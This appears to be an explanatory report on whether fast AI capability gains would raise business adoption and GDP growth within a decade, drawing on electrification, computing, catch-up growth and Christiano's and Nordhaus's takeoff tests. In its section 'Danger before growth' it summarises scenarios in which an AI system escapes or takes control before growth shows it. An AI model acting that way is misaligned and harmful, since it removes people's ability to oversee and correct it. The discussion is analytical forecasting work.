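# Whether a fast jump in AI capability would show up in business adoption and economic growth within ten years

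## Capability, adoption and output

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2020s, and economists and AI researchers disagree about how much and how soon this will affect economic growth. Some expect that within about ten years output will grow many times faster than it does now. Others expect a smaller and later rise, because firms take years to reorganise, power stations take years to build, and people need time to move into new jobs. Even people who expect the same progress in AI disagree about its effect on growth.

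Part of the disagreement comes from forecasters talking about different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues separated three dates in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), written for the research organisation RAND. The first is when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when firms have built the ability into widely used products and routines. The third is when effects on productivity or employment become large enough to measure. Computer scientists mostly forecast the first date and economists the third. A researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could therefore both be right.

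A capability jump is a large rise, within months or a few years, in what AI systems can do, whether or not anyone uses them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having a dominant one. A series of steps separates a capability jump from takeoff, and each step can take time.

### From a task to the economy

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published *What will our economic future look like?*, a set of scenarios for the US economy, in September 2026. It uses nursing as an example of a job made up of many tasks. AI can chart a patient's vital signs, order supplies for the ward and help draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. If a new model could chart vital signs without mistakes, that would be a gain in capability, but on its own it would change nothing in any hospital.

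A developer may hold a new model back for legal or strategic reasons. Once the model is on sale, a hospital that wants to use it still has to connect it to patient records, settle who is liable for a wrong entry, and satisfy its regulators. When one ward starts a trial, the hospital counts towards the breadth of adoption, which is the share of firms or workers that use AI at all. Depth of adoption is the share of their work that they do with AI, and for the hospital it is still close to zero at this stage.

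Suppose all firms are the same size, 80 percent of them use AI, and each of those does 5 percent of its work with it. AI is then used in 4 percent of all work. If the remaining firms adopted AI to the same extent, that figure would rise only to 5 percent, whereas the share of work that each firm does with AI could still rise twentyfold.

User counts are a poor guide to economic effect. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and people who expect fast diffusion (the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy) often cite that record. Their opponents, as Sarma and colleagues describe the dispute, reply that the relevant comparison is deep integration into firms' work. The opponents have the better argument about GDP, because someone can open an account and ask for a recipe without adding to national output. The ChatGPT record does show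 that the technology can now reach people within weeks, because they can use it in a browser without rebuilding a factory.

Using AI does not guarantee a productivity gain. In a randomised trial that the evaluation group METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source programmers worked 19 percent more slowly with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The mistaken belief is harder to dismiss, because much of what firms report about the benefits of AI rests on their workers' impressions. Gains also depend on how much AI can do without supervision. If a hospital ward uses AI to fill in records, it saves only part of the time the task takes when a nurse must check every entry.

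Suppose the ward does save an hour per nurse per day. If the hospital treats more patients with the same staff, output per worker and national output both rise. If it treats the same number of patients with fewer nurses, output per worker in the hospital also rises, but national output rises only when the nurses who left are producing something else, and changing occupation can take a long time. If nurses spend the hour talking with patients, care improves, but the improvement may barely show up in the statistics.

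Output also depends on related work that AI does not speed up. Anthropic gives the example of construction, where faster designs and permits from AI would lead to more projects and so more demand for builders. The speed of the crews would still limit how fast buildings go up.

### What GDP and productivity figures count

Real gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that an economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation. The US total is now over $30 trillion a year. A hospital's subscription to an AI service is a cost of treating patients, not a final service, so statisticians do not add it to the value of the treatment. A new data centre is an investment, which counts as a final good, so it adds to GDP in the year it is built, less any imported parts. AI spending can therefore raise GDP well before AI makes workers more productive, or even if it never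 does.

To see which of the two is happening, economists split growth into its sources:

*growth of output = TFP growth + α × growth of capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour*

Here α is the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital. In the United States it is about 0.4, and the labour share is about 0.6. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. If hours worked rise by 0.5 percent in a year, the capital stock by 3 percent and output by 2.5 percent, capital accounts for 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points of output growth and labour for 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The remaining 1.0 point is TFP growth.

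TFP is calculated as a remainder, so it includes measurement errors as well as improvements in technology and management. It is still useful for this question because AI that let the same people and machines produce more would raise TFP, while a boom that consisted only of building data centres would increase the capital term and leave TFP unchanged.

### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

The claim that AI will make the economy 10 percent bigger is about the level of output. If the gain arrives evenly over ten years, it adds about one percentage point to annual growth during that decade, and growth then returns to its old rate. Saying that AI will make the economy grow by 10 percent a year is a much larger claim, because it is about the growth rate, and growth compounds. An economy growing at rate *g* multiplies its output by (1 + *g*)¹⁰ in ten years and doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)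 years.

| Growth of real GDP per year | Output after ten years, as a multiple of the start | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 1.28 | 28.1 |
| 5 percent | 1.63 | 14.2 |
| 10 percent | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| 15 percent | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| 30 percent | 13.8 | 2.6 |

The first row is close to US growth over recent decades. The last row is roughly where economists start calling growth explosive, at about ten times the modern rate. Even a "slow" takeoff, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined as output doubling over four years before it ever doubles in one, requires output to grow about 19 percent a year.

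An economy that grows 5 percent a year for a decade ends up 27 percent larger than it would have been at 2.5 percent. In any single year, though, the extra 2.5 points could also be a recovery from a recession. It would take several such years in a row before anyone could be confident that trend growth had risen.

Anthropic's three scenarios include both levels of GDP and rates of growth, which need to be kept apart. By 2030, US GDP is 1.6, 8.3 or 32.4 percent higher than it would be without AI. The middle figure is consistent with Anthropic's description of that scenario, in which the economy grows at twice its normal rate, because 8.3 percent over four years is about two extra points a year. In the extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 percent a year, and Anthropic gives a doubling time of 4.5 years (compounding once a year, it comes to nearly 5). Growth climbs to 15 percent only as AI spreads,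 and this delay makes a large difference even in a scenario that Anthropic built to be extreme. GDP in 2030 is $44.4 trillion in that scenario, whereas four full years at 15 percent would have brought it above $52 trillion.

### How far capability has moved

Many AI benchmarks consist of exam questions or short exercises, which makes them hard to relate to paid work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests paid work more directly, using 240 projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. AI agents received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and trained evaluators compared the two results. The automation rate is the percentage of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good as the human one, judged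 by whether a reasonable client would accept it.

In October 2025 the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5 percent. By mid-2026 the best rate was 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and in November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Scores also rose on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a broader measure that combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scale is set by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the distance between models has meaning, as Globaia explains. Epoch AI found that the top score rose by 14 points a year from September 2024, compared with 6 a year for models without step-by-step reasoning. Growth of 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score of about 137 would bring the top score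 to roughly 167 by November 2026. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November listed Fable 5.2 at 174, about half a year ahead of that trend.

Some of the rise on the Remote Labor Index comes from more favourable test conditions. In the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed agents up to 24 hours per project, supplied more than 30 professional applications, and added a second agent to criticise the work before delivery. But in Anthropic's table the best of the other models scores 21.3 percent, and the gap between it and Fable 5.2 is about half of the whole rise since October 2025. Fable 5's budget in the mid-2026 tests was up to $150 a project. An agent that spent all of it would have cost three quarters of the median freelancer's fee, and a client has little reason to reorganise anything to save the remaining quarter.

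The 41.3 percent figure is also not a share of jobs, or even of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that needed physical labour or contact with other people, or whose success takes time to judge, and the final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that using a computer is one task among many in most jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own office. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

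The gains are also concentrated in difficult work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, called the Remote Labor Index result large and important, but found the model not appreciably better than Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for most purposes. A firm that uses AI to tidy up emails could therefore see no improvement.

### Two paths from the same gains

On a fast path, also called fast takeoff or "foom", growth in output turns explosive without first going through years of strong acceleration. On a slower transformative path, growth rises well above the modern record for years and remakes the economy, but output still takes several years or more to double. Both paths could start from the benchmark scores of November 2026, so the question is how and when the data would differ between them.

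GDP alone can mislead about which of two economies will soon grow faster. In a hypothetical example, one economy grows by 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 percent in successive years and then stays at 12 percent, so its output doubles during the ninth year. A second economy grows by 3 percent a year for four years, while AI improves mostly inside laboratories, and by 30 percent a year after that. Its output doubles early in the seventh year, even though at the end of year four it is only 13 percent above its starting point, compared with 23 percent for the first economy.

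Several years of strong and rising growth would be evidence for the slower path and against the fast one. Ordinary growth is harder to interpret because it fits equally well with the early years of a fast path and with a world in which AI never does much more than the internet did, which is roughly Anthropic's modest scenario. Sarma and colleagues note that if capability advances quickly inside laboratories while diffusion stays slow, outsiders would see little of it until the developers decided to deploy. To tell the fast path from the modest scenario, an observer needs data on the steps that come before economic growth: how much of their work firms give to AI, what a finished piece of that work costs, and how much of the research on new AI systems is already done by existing ones.

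## How quickly electric motors, computers and catch-up economies raised output

US companies began selling electric power in the early 1880s, but productivity in American factories did not start rising quickly until the 1920s. Computers also spread for years before output per hour grew faster, and the faster growth lasted only about a decade. Economists who expect AI to raise growth slowly often rely on these two cases. People who expect explosive growth can point to East Asia and China, where economies grew for decades at rates the United States has never sustained for as long.

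### Electric motors

The economic historian Paul David compared electrification with computing in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. But *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work, reports that around 1900 only 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power for factory machinery.

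*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineers' reports from the time to reconstruct what happened inside factories. In a steam-powered plant, one engine turned metal shafts that ran the length of the ceiling on each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room.

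The first factories to switch to electricity replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old pulleys and shafts. Those looms would get the highest possible score for depth of adoption in a modern survey, since they ran entirely on electricity, but the weavers' work had hardly changed.

During the 1890s some manufacturers moved to "group drive", in which each department had its own motor and a short shaft. A few gave every machine its own motor, which was called "unit drive". Neither saved much money on energy, which made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent, which lowered total costs by less than 1 percent. Rearranging the factory brought much larger gains. Once the shafts were gone, owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them,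 run cranes overhead, and put up lighter buildings. F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor who summarised manufacturers' experiences in 1901, reported that output often rose by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machines and workers.

Although engineers knew this in 1901, factories electrified slowly over the next twenty years. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes most of the slow pace before the 1920s to the cost of scrapping serviceable plants built for steam or water power. Unit drive also needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine. Toolmakers had to redesign lathes and presses to take a motor, and they were still doing so in 1928. Cheap power came late as well. In 1909 manufacturers generated the electricity for 64 percent of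 their motor capacity themselves, and utilities became the main supplier only in the following decade.

Devine's figures for US manufacturing show how far the productivity gains trailed the motors. The two productivity columns here set 1899 to 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of power for machinery | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5 percent | 100 | 100 |
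| 1909 | 25 percent | 114 | 85 |
| 1919 | 53 percent | 128 | 70 |
| 1929 | 78 percent | 220 | 107 |

By 1919 electric motors drove more than half of factory machinery, but output per hour had risen only 28 percent in the previous twenty years. It rose 72 percent over the next ten years. David and Wright found a similar acceleration in total factor productivity in manufacturing, which grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

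Electricity was probably only part of the cause. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and in the 1920s hourly wages in industry were 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. So employers had a strong reason to get more from each worker just as the new factories made that possible. British factories started electrifying later but had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power by the end of the 1930s. TFP growth in British manufacturing also rose, but only from 0.6 percent a year before 1914 to 1.9 percent between 1924 and 1937.

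The effect was also much smaller on the whole US economy than on factories. During the 1920s, TFP rose by 76 percent in manufacturing and by about 22 percent, or 2 percent a year, in the private economy. In Devine's data, real national output was a third higher in 1930, when the Depression had begun, than in 1920. That is growth of 2.9 percent a year in the decade when electrification brought its largest gains.

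### Computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (cited in Reed College's *Case of the Day*). The remark became known as the Solow paradox. David replied in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) that an observer in 1900 could have said the same of dynamos.

Computers were less common in 1987 than Solow's "everywhere" suggests. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and other office machines provided at most 1.5 percent of the services US businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, about 5 percent in 1985 and over 18 percent in 1992. A technology with a 5 percent share would have to be extraordinarily productive to noticeably raise average productivity nationwide.

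US productivity growth rose in the second half of the 1990s. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2016) reports that output per hour in the private business sector grew 1.6 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, 3.0 percent from 1995 to 2000, 2.7 percent from 2000 to 2007 and 1.7 percent from 2007 to 2013. The recession of 2008 accounts for much of the final drop, but some economists date the slowdown in total factor productivity to 2003, which would mean the period of faster growth lasted about eight years rather than twelve. Other rich countries slowed at about the same time. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Syverson, 2022) reports slower productivity growth after 2004 in 27 of 32 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

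By 2007, twelve years of faster growth had left output per hour about 15 percent higher than it would have been at 1.6 percent a year. That is a large gain for one technology, and computers may not have caused all of it. But this rise in the level of output was spread over the twelve years, and even in the best five years, growth was slower than the 3.3 percent a year of 1948 to 1973.

### The productivity J-curve

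Part of the delay may come from how output is measured. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) studies general purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy and lead to many further inventions. To benefit from one, firms have to invest in new routines, training and ways of organising work. Statisticians record a company's purchase of a machine as an investment, but if its staff then spend six months working out how to use the machine, the statistics mostly show only that the staff produced less.

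A hypothetical firm has 100 employees, each of whom produces goods worth $100,000 a year. In years 2 and 3, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work around new software. Their redesign is worth $1 million a year, but the national accounts do not include it. By year 3, half of the redesign is in use and raises the output of each employee still making goods by 10 percent. In year 4, all 100 employees are making goods again, and each produces 20 percent more than at the start.

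| Year | Goods produced | Value of redesign work | Measured output per employee | Output per employee with redesign counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10.0 million | none | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.0 million | $1.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | $9.9 million | $1.0 million | $99,000 | $109,000 |
| 4 | $12.0 million | none | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 2, although the employees are producing as much value as before. In year 4 it rises by 21 percent, but the true increase is 10 percent. A plot of measured productivity over time dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J. The statistics therefore understate productivity growth while firms are investing and overstate it when the investment raises output, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote in the version they published in 2021. The new routines also distort TFP. They are a kind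 of capital, but because nobody counted them as capital, the growth formula attributes what they produce to TFP.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated how much of this investment US firms had made alongside computers and software. Including it puts the level of TFP 11.3 percent above the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The correction therefore adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth between those dates, far less than the drop of about one percentage point in the growth of output per hour. It also raises growth before 2004, so it explains less than 0.3 points of the slowdown.

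The J-curve is a good reason not to conclude from a flat year or two that AI has failed, but it could not hide explosive growth for long. For five percentage points of growth to go unmeasured in a single year, firms would have to increase their uncounted investment by about 5 percent of GDP, or $1.5 trillion in the United States, and by at least as much again the following year. That would move so many people from ordinary production to reorganisation that employers and customers would notice, even if the national accounts did not show it.

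### Measured adoption lags

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2008) uses data on 15 technologies in 166 countries from 1820 to 2003 to estimate adoption lags, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn inferred the arrival date from the shape of the usage curve, which is steep just after a technology arrives and flattens later, so a curve that is still bending sharply indicates a recent arrival. They date the invention of steam and motor merchant ships to a 1788 patent and estimate that these ships were adopted in the United States in 1813, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

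The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. Lags shortened by 4.3 years for every ten years later that a technology was invented. This trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before digital technology. Comin and Hobijn point out that it cannot continue forever.

*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. Electricity took 49 years to arrive in the average country, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks only 2. Some recent physical technologies were much slower, with electric cars taking 37 years and solar power 56.

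These numbers depend heavily on the start date chosen, so being digital is a weak reason to group AI with 4G. Fink and colleagues date solar power from a cell that Bell Labs made in 1954, decades before solar was cheap enough for general use. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway in 2009, when it was an upgrade to existing networks. The 4G data also measure how many people live within reach of a signal, which is little evidence of how they use it. For AI, the time elapsed would be about seventy years if counted from the laboratory research of the 1950s, but almost none if counted from the release of ChatGPT.

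A more basic limitation is that the averages are of little use for estimating US growth, because the United States was usually among the first countries to adopt a new technology. Most of the average lag is the time other countries took to follow. The long US delay came after adoption, between the first electric motors and the surge of the 1920s.

Electricity took about 37 years to raise productivity growth, from 1882, when Edison began selling power, to 1919. Computers took 22 years, counting from the first personal computers in 1973 to 1995. If the wait shrank by the same proportion again, AI would raise productivity growth about 13 years after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, or around 2036. But counting from the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, computers took longer than electricity and the trend disappears, so this estimate deserves little weight.

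### Catch-up growth

Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan raised output per person by around 6 percent a year between 1960 and 1995, to nearly eight times its starting level. China's GDP grew by close to 10 percent a year for three decades after its reforms of 1978, doubling about every seven years. China's growth counts as a slower transformative path in this report. It shows that a large economy can build factories, power stations and cities, and move hundreds of millions of people into new work, at that speed for a generation.

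In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu disagreed about how much East Asia's rapid growth proves about AI. They considered AI that could do most or all of the tasks people do, and they counted growth as explosive only if it lasted at least ten years. Besiroglu gave explosive growth a 65 percent chance and cited East Asia as evidence that very fast growth is possible. Clancy gave it 10 to 20 percent. He accepted that East Asia had grown very fast but pointed out that few people think a sudden increase in intelligence was the cause.

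These countries grew fast largely by adopting what already existed elsewhere. Comin and Hobijn found that the four smaller economies had often adopted technologies invented before 1950 more slowly than sub-Saharan Africa, but adopted newer ones faster than Latin America. They also invested heavily and moved workers out of farming. The economist Alwyn Young calculated that total factor productivity (TFP) contributed surprisingly little to their growth, although others think he underestimated it.

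A country at the technological frontier has no more advanced country to copy. Jones found that US output per person has grown at about 2 percent a year for nearly 150 years, a span that includes the arrival of electricity and computers. Growth did not exceed 2.6 percent a year in any period in his table.

A capability jump might put even the United States in a position a little like South Korea's in 1960, when far better methods were available than most firms were using. South Korea, however, could buy machines that already worked and send engineers to see them running. Britain had a similar advantage with electricity, and adopted it faster than the United States had, because American firms had already made many of the mistakes. No hospital has yet reorganised around AI that outperforms its staff, so the first to try will have to find out what works. Later ones could copy them, and growth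 might then speed up sharply. But economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the best catch-up decades, so those decades are no precedent for 30 percent.

### Whether AI would take as long

Besiroglu's main objection to the historical comparison was that earlier machines each automated a small part of production, brought a modest benefit, and required many expensive changes at the same time. AI that could do whatever a person can do might take over many tasks at once and fit into existing routines as a new employee does. It is also software, and it can help install itself.

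The objection is strong for some of the causes that delayed electrification. A firm that rents AI by the month has no steam engine to write off and needs no generator of its own, and it can use the computers and internet connections it already has. Toolmakers spent decades adapting their machines to motors, while an AI system can write much of the software that connects it to a company's records. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company was lending motors to manufacturers and providing engineers to install them free of charge, because customers did not get the gains without expert help. AI could provide much of that help itself, to every customer at once.

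Other causes of delay would remain. If an AI system redesigned a hospital ward in an afternoon, the hospital would still have to settle liability and run the new arrangement for months to learn whether patients did better. Law also affected the pace of electrification, since American utilities could build large regional networks only after political changes freed them from most regulation by individual towns. Where production is physical, firms would also have to replace buildings and equipment, and AI itself needs data centres and power stations.

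New firms may be the quickest way around these obstacles. Utilities found it much easier to sell power to manufacturers who were building a plant than to those who already generated their own. A company that starts with AI has no old routines to change. But it still has to win customers from established firms, and in health care or banking it needs the same licences as they do.

Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes about AI's effect on society rest more on beliefs about the history of technology than on technical facts. That history gives limited support to either side. David and Wright, who did much to popularize the comparison between dynamos and computers, warned against using it to forecast. They thought it could show that disappointment with computers was premature, but not that a surge had to come, or when.

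A shorter delay before AI raises productivity would not necessarily mean a larger gain. If the gains arrived in five years rather than the forty that electrification took, and were as large as those of the 1920s, total factor productivity across the economy would grow by about 2 percent a year. Output would then grow perhaps 3 or 4 percent a year, which would be excellent for a decade but far from explosive. Growth of 15 or 30 percent a year would require AI to replace human labour so widely that the number of workers no longer limited output, which neither motors nor computers did.

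## Two tests for a growth explosion, by Christiano and Nordhaus

A forecast of explosive growth is hard to check unless it specifies what the data should look like before the explosion. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed a test based on the order in which output reaches two growth rates. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs in ordinary statistics, such as the share of income that goes to owners of capital.

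### Christiano's test

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output completes a four-year doubling (about 19 percent growth a year) before its first one-year doubling starts. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9 percent a year) to finish before a two-year doubling (41 percent a year) starts.

Growth of 19 percent is about twice what China managed in its best decades, so even the "slow" scenario is fast by historical standards. Christiano reasoned that developers can usually build a worse version of something before they build a good one, and that an AI system somewhat short of human ability would have almost as large an effect as one that matched it. He therefore expected firms to be using weaker systems on a huge scale, and growth to be very high already, before the strongest systems existed. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to this pattern.

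The best counterargument Christiano knew was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are close evolutionary relatives of ours, but they have built nothing like an economy. If a slightly worse AI were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and growth would stay normal until a better one arrived. He thought the analogy was weak because evolution never selected chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas AI developers try to make every model useful.

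The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had earlier defined takeoff speeds by elapsed time. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his definitions as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A six-year takeoff is moderate by Bostrom's definition but could be either slow or fast by Christiano's. Bostrom's definition also requires people to agree on when takeoff began and ended, while Christiano's requires only a series of output figures.

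AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, also checked whether world output had ever broken Christiano's pattern. For each doubling of output, the group checked whether an earlier doubling had taken at most four times as long. The Industrial Revolution fit the pattern, but two much earlier doublings did not. Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. It doubled again in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC, although it had never before doubled within 4,000 years.

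This record supports a slow takeoff less than the number of exceptions suggests. The older exception coincides with the start of farming, and farming and industry are the two best-known cases of growth moving to a lastingly higher rate. But output in 10,000 BC can only be estimated. AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia, which relies mostly on estimates by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, and his estimates for the earliest periods are thousands of years apart.

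### Four invented economies

Four hypothetical economies illustrate the test. The steady economy grows by 2.5 percent every year. The climbing economy's growth rate starts at 3 percent and rises by one percentage point a year, reaching 12 percent in year ten. The accelerating economy's growth rate doubles every year, from 3 percent to 6, 12, 24, 48 and 96. The jumping economy grows by 3 percent a year for four years and by 100 percent in the fifth.

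| Economy | Output after four years (start = 1) | Output after five years | Largest four-year rise before any one-year doubling | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.10 times | No takeoff |
| Climbing | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.49 times, in years 7 to 10 | Undecided after ten years |
| Accelerating | 1.52 | 2.24 | 2.18 times, in years 2 to 5 | Slow |
| Jumping | 1.13 | 2.25 | 1.13 times, in years 1 to 4 | Fast |

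The climbing economy doubles its output in ten years, which is clearly faster than normal growth, but it has not passed the test by then. If its growth rate kept rising by one percentage point a year, it would complete its first four-year doubling in year 19.

The accelerating economy counts as slow because its output more than doubles over four years (1.06 × 1.12 × 1.24 × 1.48 = 2.18) before its first one-year doubling, which starts in year six. People living in it might not find it slow. Growth of 12 percent in year three would be the first figure too high to be explained by an ordinary boom, and two years later growth would be 48 percent. A government that relied on annual GDP figures would have very little time to react. Christiano's "slow" also covers a much gentler economy, in which output takes several years to double and keeps doubling at that pace for decades.

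After five years the accelerating and jumping economies are almost exactly the same size, but only the accelerating economy's GDP shows any sign of the one-year doubling beforehand. Output in the jumping economy also multiplies by 2.18 between the start of year two and the end of year five, but nearly all of that rise comes from the one-year doubling. This is why Christiano required the four-year doubling to be complete before the one-year doubling.

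### When AI is still a small part of the economy

GDP might seem to jump even if AI improves steadily. The online essay *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* divides the economy into a part driven by AI and a part driven by everything else. If the AI part starts very small and grows much faster than the rest, it barely affects total output until shortly before it overtakes the rest.

Christiano answered with a calculation that assumes AI is a perfect substitute for human work, so total output is human output plus AI output, and that AI output triples every year. In the four years before AI output equals human output, it rises from 1/81 of human output to 1/27, 1/9, 1/3 and finally the same size. If human output stays constant, total output grows by about 2, 7, 20 and 50 percent in those four years and by 100 percent in the fifth. Total output multiplies by 1.98 over the first four years,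 and ordinary growth in human output takes that past 2, so this path only just counts as slow.

A little algebra shows why tripling is close to the boundary. Let *h* be human output, *a* AI output, and *k* the number by which AI output multiplies each year. The first one-year doubling starts when

*h + ka = 2(h + a)*, which gives *a = h / (k − 2)*.

When *k* is 3, AI output has to match human output before total output can double in a year, and by then total output has already doubled. When *k* is 10, the one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output. Total output has risen by only about 12 percent at that point, not counting ordinary growth, so takeoff is fast. The essay is therefore right if the AI sector grows tenfold a year, but not if it only doubles.

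At the time of his reply, Christiano thought the economic output of AI was growing more than threefold a year. He expected several things to slow it. Humans and AI produce more together than the sum of what each produces alone, and even a modest effect of this kind spreads the rise in output over more years. AI research also needs computers and large experimental training runs, so doubling research labour would not double progress. And investment cannot keep multiplying once it has reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

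Takeoff could also be faster if most AI systems worked on AI research, which only a small minority of people do. Progress in AI could then speed up once AI systems were doing the work of millions of people rather than billions, long before they accounted for much of GDP.

The main disagreement is over how much human help AI will continue to need. One participant in the discussion thought the need was small enough to ignore, but said a slow takeoff would be likely if it were not. Current experience supports Christiano's view, since a person still sets the task and checks the result for most AI output in 2026. This is weaker evidence about later systems, because full automation would remove the need to hand work back and forth.

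Christiano has become less confident in a slow takeoff. He gave a fast one a 30 percent chance in 2018, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of his debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, reported about one in three. In his reply to the essay, he gave 40 to 50 percent, although he put almost all of that on paths close to the boundary between fast and slow. He thinks takeoff will very probably be slow if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars a year before AI transforms the economy, but could go either way if revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions by then.

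Quick progress in AI capability makes a fast result more likely. For output to double over four years first, firms have to use weaker systems widely and for long enough to raise output. If much stronger systems arrive two years after the weaker ones, firms may not have time to do that.

The way statisticians measure prices could also affect the result. Suppose households spend half their money on goods that AI makes ten times cheaper and half on goods whose prices do not change. The same basket then costs 55 percent of what it did, so the same spending buys 1.8 times as much. If the first group of goods became 10,000 times cheaper, the same spending would still buy just under twice as much. Measured output could therefore fail to double within a year even if AI had made some goods almost free.

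### Danger before growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI forecaster who was the contact author for AI Impacts' historical check, later argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the test measures the wrong thing. He was concerned with the point of no return, the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Faster growth and a loss of control would both result from more capable AI, but they need not happen together. World output can't speed up until firms use AI across the economy, whereas an AI system could take control sooner because it would only have to overcome whoever opposed it.

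Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and they dominated the oceans. World output was still on roughly its old trend, and its growth did not pick up strongly until around 1850. People in the conquered countries had lost control of their future long before the change was visible in GDP.

He also described a scenario for each way the test could mislead. In one, companies take years to deploy robots and self-driving cars, while research speeds up enormously. Everyone can see the danger coming, but world growth jumps from 3 percent to 300 percent without a period near 30 percent, so the test gives "fast". In the other, a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon escapes human control, but it is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output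 doubles over four years first and the test gives "slow".

Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to speed up before any point of no return. AI products take much less time to develop than earlier inventions did, so companies could deploy a model and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one was ready. The comments on Kokotajlo's post also include a concession that the Industrial Revolution is weaker evidence for part of the argument than it had seemed.

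The objection is strong against using GDP as a warning of danger, but much weaker against using Christiano's test to measure growth. How fast the economy grows is a separate question from whether people stay in control.

In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measured takeoff by AI capability instead of GDP. His measure is the time between AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could do all of them. Slow adoption cannot distort this measure, but someone has to judge what a system "could readily" do, and there are no official statistics on that as there are for GDP.

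### Nordhaus's six indicators

Nordhaus, a Nobel laureate in economics, tested whether the economy was heading for a "singularity", by which he meant a large and lasting acceleration of growth. His paper circulated from 2015 and appeared in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in January 2021, before nearly all business use of generative AI.

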